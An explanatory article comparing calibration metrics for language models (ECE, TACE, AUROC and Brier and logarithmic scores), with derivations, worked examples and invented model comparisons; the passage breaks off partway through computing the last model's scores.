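# Why comparing the calibration of language models needs the Brier score as well as ECE, TACE and AUROC

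## What calibration means and how the four metrics are computed

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A large language model (LLM) is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, those with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and so on for every confidence level. Calibration matters because models still make mistakes, and a trustworthy confidence figure helps a user decide which answers to check.

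Researchers who compare models on calibration usually report one or more of four metrics: expected calibration error (ECE), thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), and the Brier score. These metrics measure different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figure. Most comparisons therefore come from research papers, which differ in the metrics they use.

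### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Take a test of $N$ questions. On question $i$ the model gives an answer with confidence $c_i$, the probability between 0 and 1 that this answer is correct. Write $z_i = 1$ if the answer is in fact correct and $z_i = 0$ if it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$, and it ignores confidence altogether. Calibration is a condition on the two together:

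$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

A model can meet this condition without being very useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration with two models that are both right 90% of the time, where only one gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. That model is the better one. But a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 would satisfy the condition perfectly, and its confidence would not flag any mistakes. Strict calibration is therefore only part of what people want from a confidence score, and much of the trouble with the metrics comes from this gap.

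There are three common ways to get $c_i$ out of an LLM:

- **Token probabilities.** The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, so a researcher can multiply these along the answer or, in a multiple-choice test, read off the probability of the letter "B".
- **A stated number.** The researcher asks the model to write down how sure it is, and the model writes "80%".
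- **Agreement among samples.** The researcher puts the same question to the model many times and takes the share of samples that agree with the answer.

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses stated numbers, agreement among samples and P(True), a hybrid method in which the model judges whether its own answer is true and the researcher reads the probability of that judgement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated numbers, or the reverse. A calibration score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was used to compute it.

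### ECE and the Brier score on ten answers

On a real test, few answers share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the calibration condition at each value of $p$. Researchers get round this by sorting answers into bins. For ECE, Guo and colleagues cut the scale from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

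$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is the best possible value. The Brier score, in the form that LLM papers most often use, needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\text{correctness Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here are both on ten invented answers, six of them correct.

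| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |

The squared gaps add up to 2.31, so the correctness Brier score is 0.231. More than a third of that comes from answer 4, the confident mistake.

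For ECE, take five bins, each 0.2 wide. Answers 1 to 4 fall in the top bin, with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.15. Answers 5 to 8 have mean confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.25. Answers 9 and 10 have mean confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.05. Weighted by size, that gives

$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17.$$

With ten bins instead of five, each confidence value gets its own bin. The two correct answers at 0.8 no longer offset the two wrong ones at 0.7, so ECE rises to 0.33 even though the model and its answers haven't changed. The Brier score stays at 0.231. Ten answers are far too few for a serious ECE and exaggerate the increase, but computing ECE always requires choosing bins, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes the usual 10, 15 or 20 as arbitrary.

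### AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Write $c^{+}$ for the confidence of a random correct answer and $c^{-}$ for that of a random wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A higher AUROC is better. A value of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and a model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness gets 0.5. The ten answers above make $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in three, so AUROC is $17.5/24$, or about 0.73.

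AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all ten leaves it at 0.73, although the model goes from overconfident (mean confidence 0.77 against an accuracy of 0.6) to badly underconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore class AUROC as a measure of ranking, separate from calibration. It still belongs in the comparison because it measures how well confidence separates good answers from bad, which the model that gives every answer 0.9 fails to do.

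### TACE

ECE measures calibration only for the answer the model chose. In a multiple-choice test, the model also assigns a probability to every other option, and those probabilities can be well or poorly calibrated too. Lane calls calibration on the chosen option alone top-label calibration. Class-wise calibration is stricter and requires each option's probability to be calibrated separately. Full calibration is stricter still and requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated jointly.

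TACE is a class-wise measure. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, built it in two steps. They first changed the bins. A neural network's confidences crowd towards the top of the scale, so with equal-width bins one or two of them typically supply most of ECE. Nixon and colleagues therefore moved the boundaries until each bin held the same number of predictions, and did this for every class. With $K$ classes and $R$ bins per class:

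$$\text{adaptive calibration error} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{conf}(r,k)$ is the mean probability the model gave to class $k$ in bin $r$, and $\text{acc}(r,k)$ is the share of cases in that bin whose true class was $k$.

With many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, so they fill most of the bins and dilute the score. The second step, which gives TACE, is to apply the same formula only to probabilities above a threshold, such as 0.01. If a model gives four options 0.70, 0.25, 0.045 and 0.005, the first three count and the last does not. According to Lane, the inventors recommend the threshold only for problems with more than 100 classes.

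TACE values from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula varies. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) weights each bin by its share of the data and still divides by the number of bins. With ten bins, the formula as printed gives a value at least ten times smaller than it would be without the weights. The paper also reports that the ranking of methods changes with the threshold and the number of bins. TACE is also harder to interpret for LLMs. Nixon and colleagues worked with image classes, which mean the same thing in every picture, but "option C" in a multiple-choice exam is a different claim in every question, so a class-wise error for the letter C has no such obvious meaning.

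### Two Brier scores, and the event each one is about

All four metrics predate today's LLMs. Brier proposed his score for the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), so that forecasters would have no reason to state anything other than what they expected. AUROC was already a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes when Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). Later work usually cites their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Guo and colleagues applied ECE to deep neural networks in 2017, and TACE followed in 2019.

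Brier's original score differs from the correctness Brier score above. It takes in the probability of every possible outcome. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to option $k$ on question $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the true option and 0 for the others:

$$\text{full-distribution Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The summed Brier score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for total confidence in the wrong option every time, while the correctness version runs from 0 to 1. Lane and Ashukha et al. also divide the sum by $K$, which changes the scale but not the ranking of models on a single test. Readers comparing scores across tests or papers have to check which convention each one uses.

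More importantly, the two versions score different things. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The comparison is fair because both forecasters predict the same event and neither can affect whether it happens. For such an event the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

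ECE also began with an event that was the same for every classifier. Naeini and colleagues compared the predicted probability of a yes-or-no event, which the data determined, with how often that event occurred. Guo and colleagues changed the event to whether the network's top prediction is correct, and the LLM papers have followed them. The event used to score a model therefore depends partly on the model's own prediction.

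Suppose a test question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Model X puts probability 0.28 on Sydney and 0.24 on each of the others, so it answers Sydney with confidence 0.28. Model Y answers Canberra with confidence 0.7 and puts 0.1 on each of the others. The event scored for X is "Sydney is correct", which is false, so the squared gap is $0.28^2 = 0.078$. The event scored for Y is "Canberra is correct", which is true, so the squared gap is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. X therefore gets a slightly better correctness Brier score than Y, even though X spread its probability almost evenly and answered wrongly, while Y answered correctly with good confidence.

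The full-distribution Brier score again judges both models on the same event, the true option. Y scores 0.12 on the question, and X scores 0.77 because it gave Canberra a probability of only 0.24.

Ashukha and colleagues raised this objection to AUROC in work on image classifiers. Each model gets different items right and wrong, so the AUROCs of two models measure how well they tell right from wrong on two different problems. They drew this conclusion only for AUROC, but the Canberra question shows that the same reasoning applies to the correctness Brier score, and to ECE whenever the bins hold each model's own answers.

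The full-distribution score works for multiple-choice tests but not for open questions, because it needs a fixed list of options and a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) partly works around this by having an LLM give several candidate answers, each with a confidence, and computing the Brier score on either the top candidate or all of them pooled. Pooling takes more of the model's possible answers into account, but each model still writes its own candidates, so two models are not scored on the same event. Yang and colleagues provide a common event by having two models judge the same pool of answers, but this tests how well a model judges answers it is given and leaves out how it rates the one it would have given.

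Most published comparisons have neither a shared pool nor a full list of probabilities. For example, model X might have an ECE of 0.04 and get 62% of the questions right, while model Y has an ECE of 0.09 and gets 78% right. X looks better calibrated and Y is more accurate, but it is unclear which has the better probabilities. X could have reached 0.04 by assigning a probability of 0.66 to every answer, right or wrong. Y's larger error might come from a slight, uniform overconfidence that a simple correction would remove, or from a cluster of confident mistakes that rescaling the probabilities could not single out.

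## What can be proved about each metric

Suppose a model knows the true chance that each of its answers is correct. A metric for comparing models should give this model its best expected score when it reports exactly those chances. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a score proper. With a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, any other report has a worse expected score.

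### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

Take one answer that has chance $p$ of being correct, and let the model report confidence $c$. With probability $p$ the squared gap is $(1-c)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $c^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model cannot change $p(1-p)$. The other term, $(c-p)^2$, is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the model reports the true chance. If $p$ is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

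Without the squaring, the Brier score would not reward honest confidence. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be $p + c(1-2p)$, which falls as $c$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. A forecaster who believed 70% would then get the best expected score by reporting 100%.

The proof for the full-distribution Brier score applies the same algebra to each option. If option $k$ is the true one with probability $q_k$ and the model reports $p_k$, the expected score on the question is

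$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1-q_k),$$

which is smallest only when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$.

Both proofs hold the event fixed. For the correctness Brier score, this means the model's answer is already fixed, so the proof doesn't cover how much the model could improve its score by giving a different answer.

### ECE and TACE can be perfect for a useless forecast

Suppose a model takes a very long test, and its answers have a 0.9 chance of being correct on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. If it reports those probabilities as its confidence, its ECE is zero. If it gives the same answers but reports 0.6 every time, its ECE is also zero, because 60% of its answers are correct. Reporting the true probabilities therefore minimizes ECE, but so does reporting a constant that carries no information about which answers to trust. The Brier score is better for the true probabilities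 (0.15) than for the constant (0.24).

TACE has the same weakness. If a model puts 0.25 on every option in a four-option exam where each letter is correct a quarter of the time, its TACE will approach zero as the test gets longer. Its full-distribution Brier score will be 0.75, which reflects that it is only guessing. TACE also ignores probabilities below its threshold, so moving probability among options that stay below it does not change the score.

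*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) concludes that calibration metrics should be used during development to check whether a system needs adjusting, and should not be used to decide which system has the better probabilities. The 0.9 and 0.3 example supports the second point. It also shows that the usual fix of reporting accuracy next to ECE isn't enough, because the two models also have the same accuracy.

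### On a finite test the flat forecast does better

So far, the honest and flat reports have had the same ECE. On a real test, which has a limited number of questions, the honest report usually has a worse (higher) ECE.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) compares two ways of reporting confidence on a test of two questions, with true chances of 25% and 75%. The honest report gives those chances, and the flat report gives 50% both times. If each distinct confidence gets its own bin, the expected ECE is 0.375 for the honest report and 0.1875 for the flat one, so the flat report gets the better score. The smoothed relatives of ECE that the paper examines have the same fault to a lesser degree. For one of them, the figures are 0.234 and 0.1875.

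The cause is sampling noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 90% of its 90% answers right. ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin before averaging, so a lucky surplus in one bin can't cancel an unlucky shortfall in another. If all the answers sit in a single bin, surpluses and shortfalls cancel before anyone takes an absolute value. Writing $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$,

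$$\sum_m w_m\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

The left side is the model's ECE, and the right side is its ECE after every confidence is replaced by the model's average confidence. Hartline and colleagues prove this inequality for ECE with and without bins, and it holds for every possible set of outcomes, not just on average. Replacing the confidences with their average therefore never makes a model's ECE worse, even though it removes all information about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

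For example, if the model gave each of the ten invented answers from the previous section their mean confidence of 0.77, its ten-bin ECE would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.231 to 0.269.

Larger tests shrink the flat report's advantage but don't remove it. With 500 questions at a true chance of 0.9 and 500 at 0.3, the honest report has an average ECE of about 0.014 and the flat report about 0.010. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rates. With $n$ questions and $m$ bins, an honest model that spreads its answers over the bins has an error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ from noise alone, while a constant one has an error of order $\sqrt{1/n}$, so finer bins make the honest model look worse.

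In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) named the property that ECE lacks. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the lowest expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. They studied forecasts made one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast, and found that almost every existing calibration measure is far from truthful. In one of their examples, the events come in threes: a fair coin toss, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The tosses rarely split exactly in half, so the 50% forecasts show some error. A forecaster can remove that error by waiting for the toss and then saying 50% again for whichever of the other two events has the opposite outcome. The 50% forecasts then come true exactly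 half the time and ECE is zero, even though the forecaster gave 50% to events whose outcomes were certain. A language model normally gets no feedback between benchmark questions, so it couldn't do this, but it could still use the averaging trick, which needs no feedback.

Proper scoring rules were the exception in that survey because they are truthful by definition. But they lack what Haghtalab and colleagues call completeness, which requires the average error of a correct forecaster to vanish as the number of forecasts grows. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, yet their Brier score is 0.25 however many tosses there are. The Brier score therefore does not measure calibration alone, and it is a mistake to report a difference in Brier scores as a difference in calibration.

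Hartline and colleagues showed that, for a test graded all at once, a measure can be truthful and still measure only calibration. They add up the gaps $c_i - z_i$ in each bin, square the total, and sum over bins without dividing by bin size. For honest reports, the expected square in a bin is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over its answers, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The expected sum over all bins is therefore the same however the answers are grouped, so pooling them doesn't improve the expected score. Their final measure uses two bins and averages over every position of the boundary between them.

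For a calibrated model and questions drawn at random, the expected value of this repaired measure is exactly the expected Brier score divided by the number of questions, so the two give the same ranking of calibrated models. Lu and colleagues extended the construction to several classes and proved that the ranking still holds if the models are nearly calibrated. They warn that language models can be far from calibrated after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the guarantee may then fail.

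*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for forecasts made one at a time, no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can be exactly truthful. The paper also constructs a measure that comes extremely close, by adding a small squared-error term (in effect a little of the Brier score) to an ordinary calibration error.

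### What AUROC leaves out

Halving every confidence left the AUROC of the ten answers unchanged. Replacing each confidence $c$ with $g(c)$ also leaves AUROC unchanged for any strictly increasing function $g$. If a correct answer has confidence $c^{+}$ and a wrong answer has confidence $c^{-}$, then $g(c^{+}) > g(c^{-})$ exactly when $c^{+} > c^{-}$, and $g(c^{+}) = g(c^{-})$ exactly when $c^{+} = c^{-}$. Each such pair therefore contributes the same amount to AUROC as before.

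In the test with true chances of 0.9 and 0.3, a third model might report confidences of 0.65 and 0.55. These rank the answers correctly but differ by only 0.1, while the true chances differ by 0.6.

| Report on the two halves | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (honest) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (flat) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 (timid) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

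The honest and flat reports have the same ECE, and the honest and timid reports have the same AUROC. The Brier score is the only single metric that ranks the honest report above both of the others. Reporting ECE and AUROC together would also identify the honest model as the best here, but only because it does at least as well as the others on both. When one model has the better ECE and the other has the better AUROC, the two metrics together don't rank them.

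AUROC stays the same when a fixed increasing rule maps each confidence to a new one. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a trained model's probabilities, raises them all to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. With three or more options, the new confidence depends on all the probabilities and not only the highest, so temperature scaling can change AUROC. Suppose one question has probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Squaring and rescaling leaves the confidence on the first question at 0.50 but raises it on the second from 0.48 to 0.63, which reverses their order.

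AUROC also has a problem that no adjustment of confidence can fix, which is that its right-or-wrong labels depend on each model's own mistakes, as Ashukha and colleagues object. For example, a test might have 60 easy questions, 30 hard ones and 10 trick questions. Model A gets the easy ones right with confidence 0.95, the hard ones wrong with confidence 0.3, and the trick ones wrong with confidence 0.95. Model B does the same, except that it gets the hard ones right with confidence 0.95.

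Model A has an AUROC of 0.875 and model B has 0.5. Neither model lowers its confidence on the trick questions. B's AUROC is lower only because B no longer makes the 30 mistakes that were easy to flag. B has the better correctness Brier score, 0.093 against 0.119.

Ashukha and colleagues accept comparing models' scores when the labels are the same for every model, as in a test of whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Gneiting and Raftery's more general rule is that scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two language models taking the same exam don't meet that condition if each is scored on its own answers.

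### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score combines calibration with other things, and the meteorologist Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Sort the answers into groups that share exactly the same confidence. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of all answers, with confidence $C_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the accuracy over the whole test. The algebra from the proof of propriety works inside each group, with the observed accuracy in place of the true chance, so the mean squared gap in group $k$ is $(C_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging over groups gives

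$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (C_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

The variance of the outcome over the whole test is $a(1-a)$. Like any variance, it is the average variance within groups plus the variance between them:

$$a(1-a) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k) + \sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2.$$

Solving this for the within-group part and substituting it above gives Murphy's decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (C_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

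Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the confidences separate the answers into groups of different accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. In the test with true chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the honest and the flat report both have zero reliability error and an uncertainty of 0.24. The honest report has a resolution of 0.09 and the flat report has none, which accounts for the whole difference between their Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.24.

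Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the parts more practically, as differences between scores. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Reliability is the improvement from replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much lower the score of those corrected confidences is than that of the constant forecast. For the ten invented answers, the Brier score of 0.231 splits into 0.156 for reliability, minus 0.165 for resolution, plus 0.24 for uncertainty. Correcting the confidences in each group would lower the score to 0.075.

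That 0.075 is unrealistically good, because most of the groups hold only one or two answers and the correction just copies the outcomes. Siegert notes that this kind of estimate goes wrong when there are nearly as many groups as forecasts. Most researchers use bins instead, but then the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score. With five bins for the ten answers, they sum to 0.260. The remainder comes from variation inside the bins. The two answers at 0.8 were correct and the two at 0.7 were wrong, and replacing all four confidences with 0.75 erases that information. A paper that reports binned components should therefore also report the remainder.

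The Brier score also limits how large ECE can be. The mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their mean. Applying this inside each bin, and then across bins, gives

$$\text{Brier} \;\ge\; \sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 \;\ge\; \Bigl(\sum_m w_m\,|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m|\Bigr)^2 = \text{ECE}^2,$$

whatever bins the researcher picks. The guarantee is loose. A Brier score of 0.04 only ensures that ECE is at most 0.2. In the other direction there isn't much of a guarantee at all, since a model that says 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25.

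### When the uncertainty term belongs to the model

The uncertainty term is the same for all weather forecasters being compared, because it depends only on how often it rained. With correctness scores, the outcome is whether the model's own answer was right, so $a$ in $a(1-a)$ is the model's accuracy and the term can differ between models. It is 0.24 for a model that gets 60% right and 0.16 for one that gets 80% right. Part of the difference between two models' correctness Brier scores therefore comes from their accuracy, even if their confidences are equally good.

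This favours the more accurate model when accuracies are above 50%, which many readers will accept, but it favours the less accurate model when they are below 50%. A model that gets 10% of answers right and always gives 10% confidence has a correctness Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A model that gets 90% right and always gives 90% confidence has the same score, and one that gets 60% right and always gives 60% confidence has a much worse score of 0.24. On a hard benchmark, where accuracies can be low, the correctness Brier score can therefore rank a worse model first because its failures are predictable.

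A model can even improve its expected correctness Brier score by giving a worse answer. Lu and colleagues give an example with four options whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. A model that reports the true probabilities picks the most likely option with confidence 0.5, and its expected score is 0.25. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly and the tie-break selects an option with a true probability of 0.25, the expected score improves to 0.19. A model that states its confidence in words could get a perfect score by choosing the impossible option and stating 0% confidence.

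The repair is short. Lu and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so the loss on each question becomes $(c-z)^2 + (1-z)$. If the chosen answer has true chance $q$ and the model reports it honestly, the expected loss is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q) = 1 - q^2,$$

which falls steadily as $q$ rises. The best strategy is now to give the likeliest answer and report its true chance. The loss needs only a confidence and a grade, so the same algebra works for open questions.

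For multiple-choice tests, the full-distribution Brier score avoids the problem without any added term. Its uncertainty is $\sum_k \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$, where $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of questions on which option $k$ is correct. This depends only on the answer key, so it is the same for every model (0.75 if four options are correct equally often), and any difference between two models' scores comes from reliability and resolution.

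One could also divide the correctness score by $a(1-a)$ and report the improvement over a constant forecast, which meteorologists call a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Murphy's proof that, for the Brier score, the gain from dishonest reports shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows. But that proof assumes the forecaster can't affect the events, and a language model changes the denominator whenever it changes an answer.

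### The logarithmic score

The Brier score is not the only strictly proper score. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true option, and lower is again better. If the true probabilities are $q_k$ and the model reports $p_k$, the expected score is

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. Applied to correctness, the score is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

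The two scores differ most in what they charge for confident mistakes:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Squared gap | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting a probability depends only on the size of the error. Saying 0.59 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.0081 to the expected score, and so does saying 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, the second error adds almost nine times as much as the first. That larger penalty makes sense when a model is deployed where rare failures do serious harm, because reporting a one-in-ten chance of failure as one in a hundred is then often a much worse mistake than reporting an even chance as 0.59.

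If a model gives one wrong answer in ten thousand with 100% confidence, its average logarithmic score is infinite, however good its other answers are. Researchers can cap confidence just below 1, but the penalty for each such mistake then depends on the cap: 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999. The Brier score needs no cap because it is bounded.

Using a logarithmic score doesn't remove the accuracy problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that proper scores in general split into parts for reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For a logarithmic score on correctness, the uncertainty part still depends on the model's accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%.

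On multiple-choice questions, the two scores can also rank two forecasts for the same question differently. Suppose one model puts 0.5 on the true option and 0.5 on one wrong option, while another puts 0.46 on the true option and 0.18 on each of three wrong ones. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true option, so it is lower, and therefore better, for the first model (0.69 against 0.78). The full-distribution Brier score is better for the second (0.39 against 0.50), because the first model put so much probability on a single wrong option. Both scores are strictly proper, so propriety can't determine which ranking is right. Such disagreements may be uncommon in practice, since Ashukha and colleagues found the two scores highly correlated across a wide range of image classifiers.

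## Four worked cases in which the metrics choose different models

When two metrics rank two real models differently, it is hard to tell which metric is wrong, because nobody knows the true chance that each answer is correct. The four models below are invented to avoid this problem. Each answers 100 four-option questions using only one or two confidence levels, so a reader can check every score by hand.

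| Model | Questions | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.95 | 54 |
| A | 40 | 0.75 | 26 |
| B | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 0.90 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0.98 | 49 |
| D | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

Model D is very accurate on half the material and guesses at random on the rest. The 12.5 is an expected count, since random guesses among four options are right a quarter of the time. The full-distribution Brier score also needs the probabilities of the options a model did not choose, so we assume each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over them. An answer with confidence 0.95 then leaves about 0.017 for each of the other three options.

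### The scores step by step

Model A's 60 more confident answers have an accuracy of 0.90, a gap of 0.05 from their confidence. The other 40 have an accuracy of 0.65, a gap of 0.10. That gives

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07.$$

For AUROC, A's 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in $54 \times 14 = 756$ of them and ties in $54 \times 6 + 26 \times 14 = 688$. Counting ties as half gives $1{,}100/1{,}600$, or 0.69. The correctness Brier score is

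$$\frac{54 \times 0.05^2 + 6 \times 0.95^2 + 26 \times 0.25^2 + 14 \times 0.75^2}{100} = \frac{15.05}{100} = 0.1505.$$

The even spread makes the full-distribution score easy to compute. If the chosen option is right, the squared gaps over all four options add up to

$$(1-c)^2 + 3\left(\frac{1-c}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}(1-c)^2.$$

If it is wrong, one of the other three options is the true one, and the sum is

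$$c^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1-c}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{1-c}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}c^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Averaging over the test gives

$$\text{full-distribution Brier} = \tfrac{4}{3} \times \text{correctness Brier} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{share of wrong answers}.$$

For A, this is $0.2007 + 0.1333 = 0.334$. With an even spread, the full-distribution score is the correctness score, slightly enlarged, plus a penalty for every wrong answer. With $K$ options, the correctness score is multiplied by $K/(K-1)$ and the penalty is $(K-2)/(K-1)$. Both values approach 1 as $K$ grows, so the formula approaches the repaired loss of Lu and colleagues.

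Model B has a single group whose accuracy equals its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50. Its Brier scores are

$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.240 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{4}{3}(0.240) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.40) = 0.587.$$

Model C understates its confidence by 0.1 on the answers it gets right and overstates it by 0.6 on the others, so its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.35$. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, which makes its AUROC 1. Its Brier scores are

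$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.185 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{4}{3}(0.185) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.50) = 0.580.$$

Model D is calibrated in both groups, so its ECE is 0. Its 61.5 right and 38.5 wrong answers make 2,367.75 expected pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in $49 \times 37.5 = 1{,}837.5$ and ties in $49 \times 1 + 12.5 \times 37.5 = 517.75$, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Its Brier scores are

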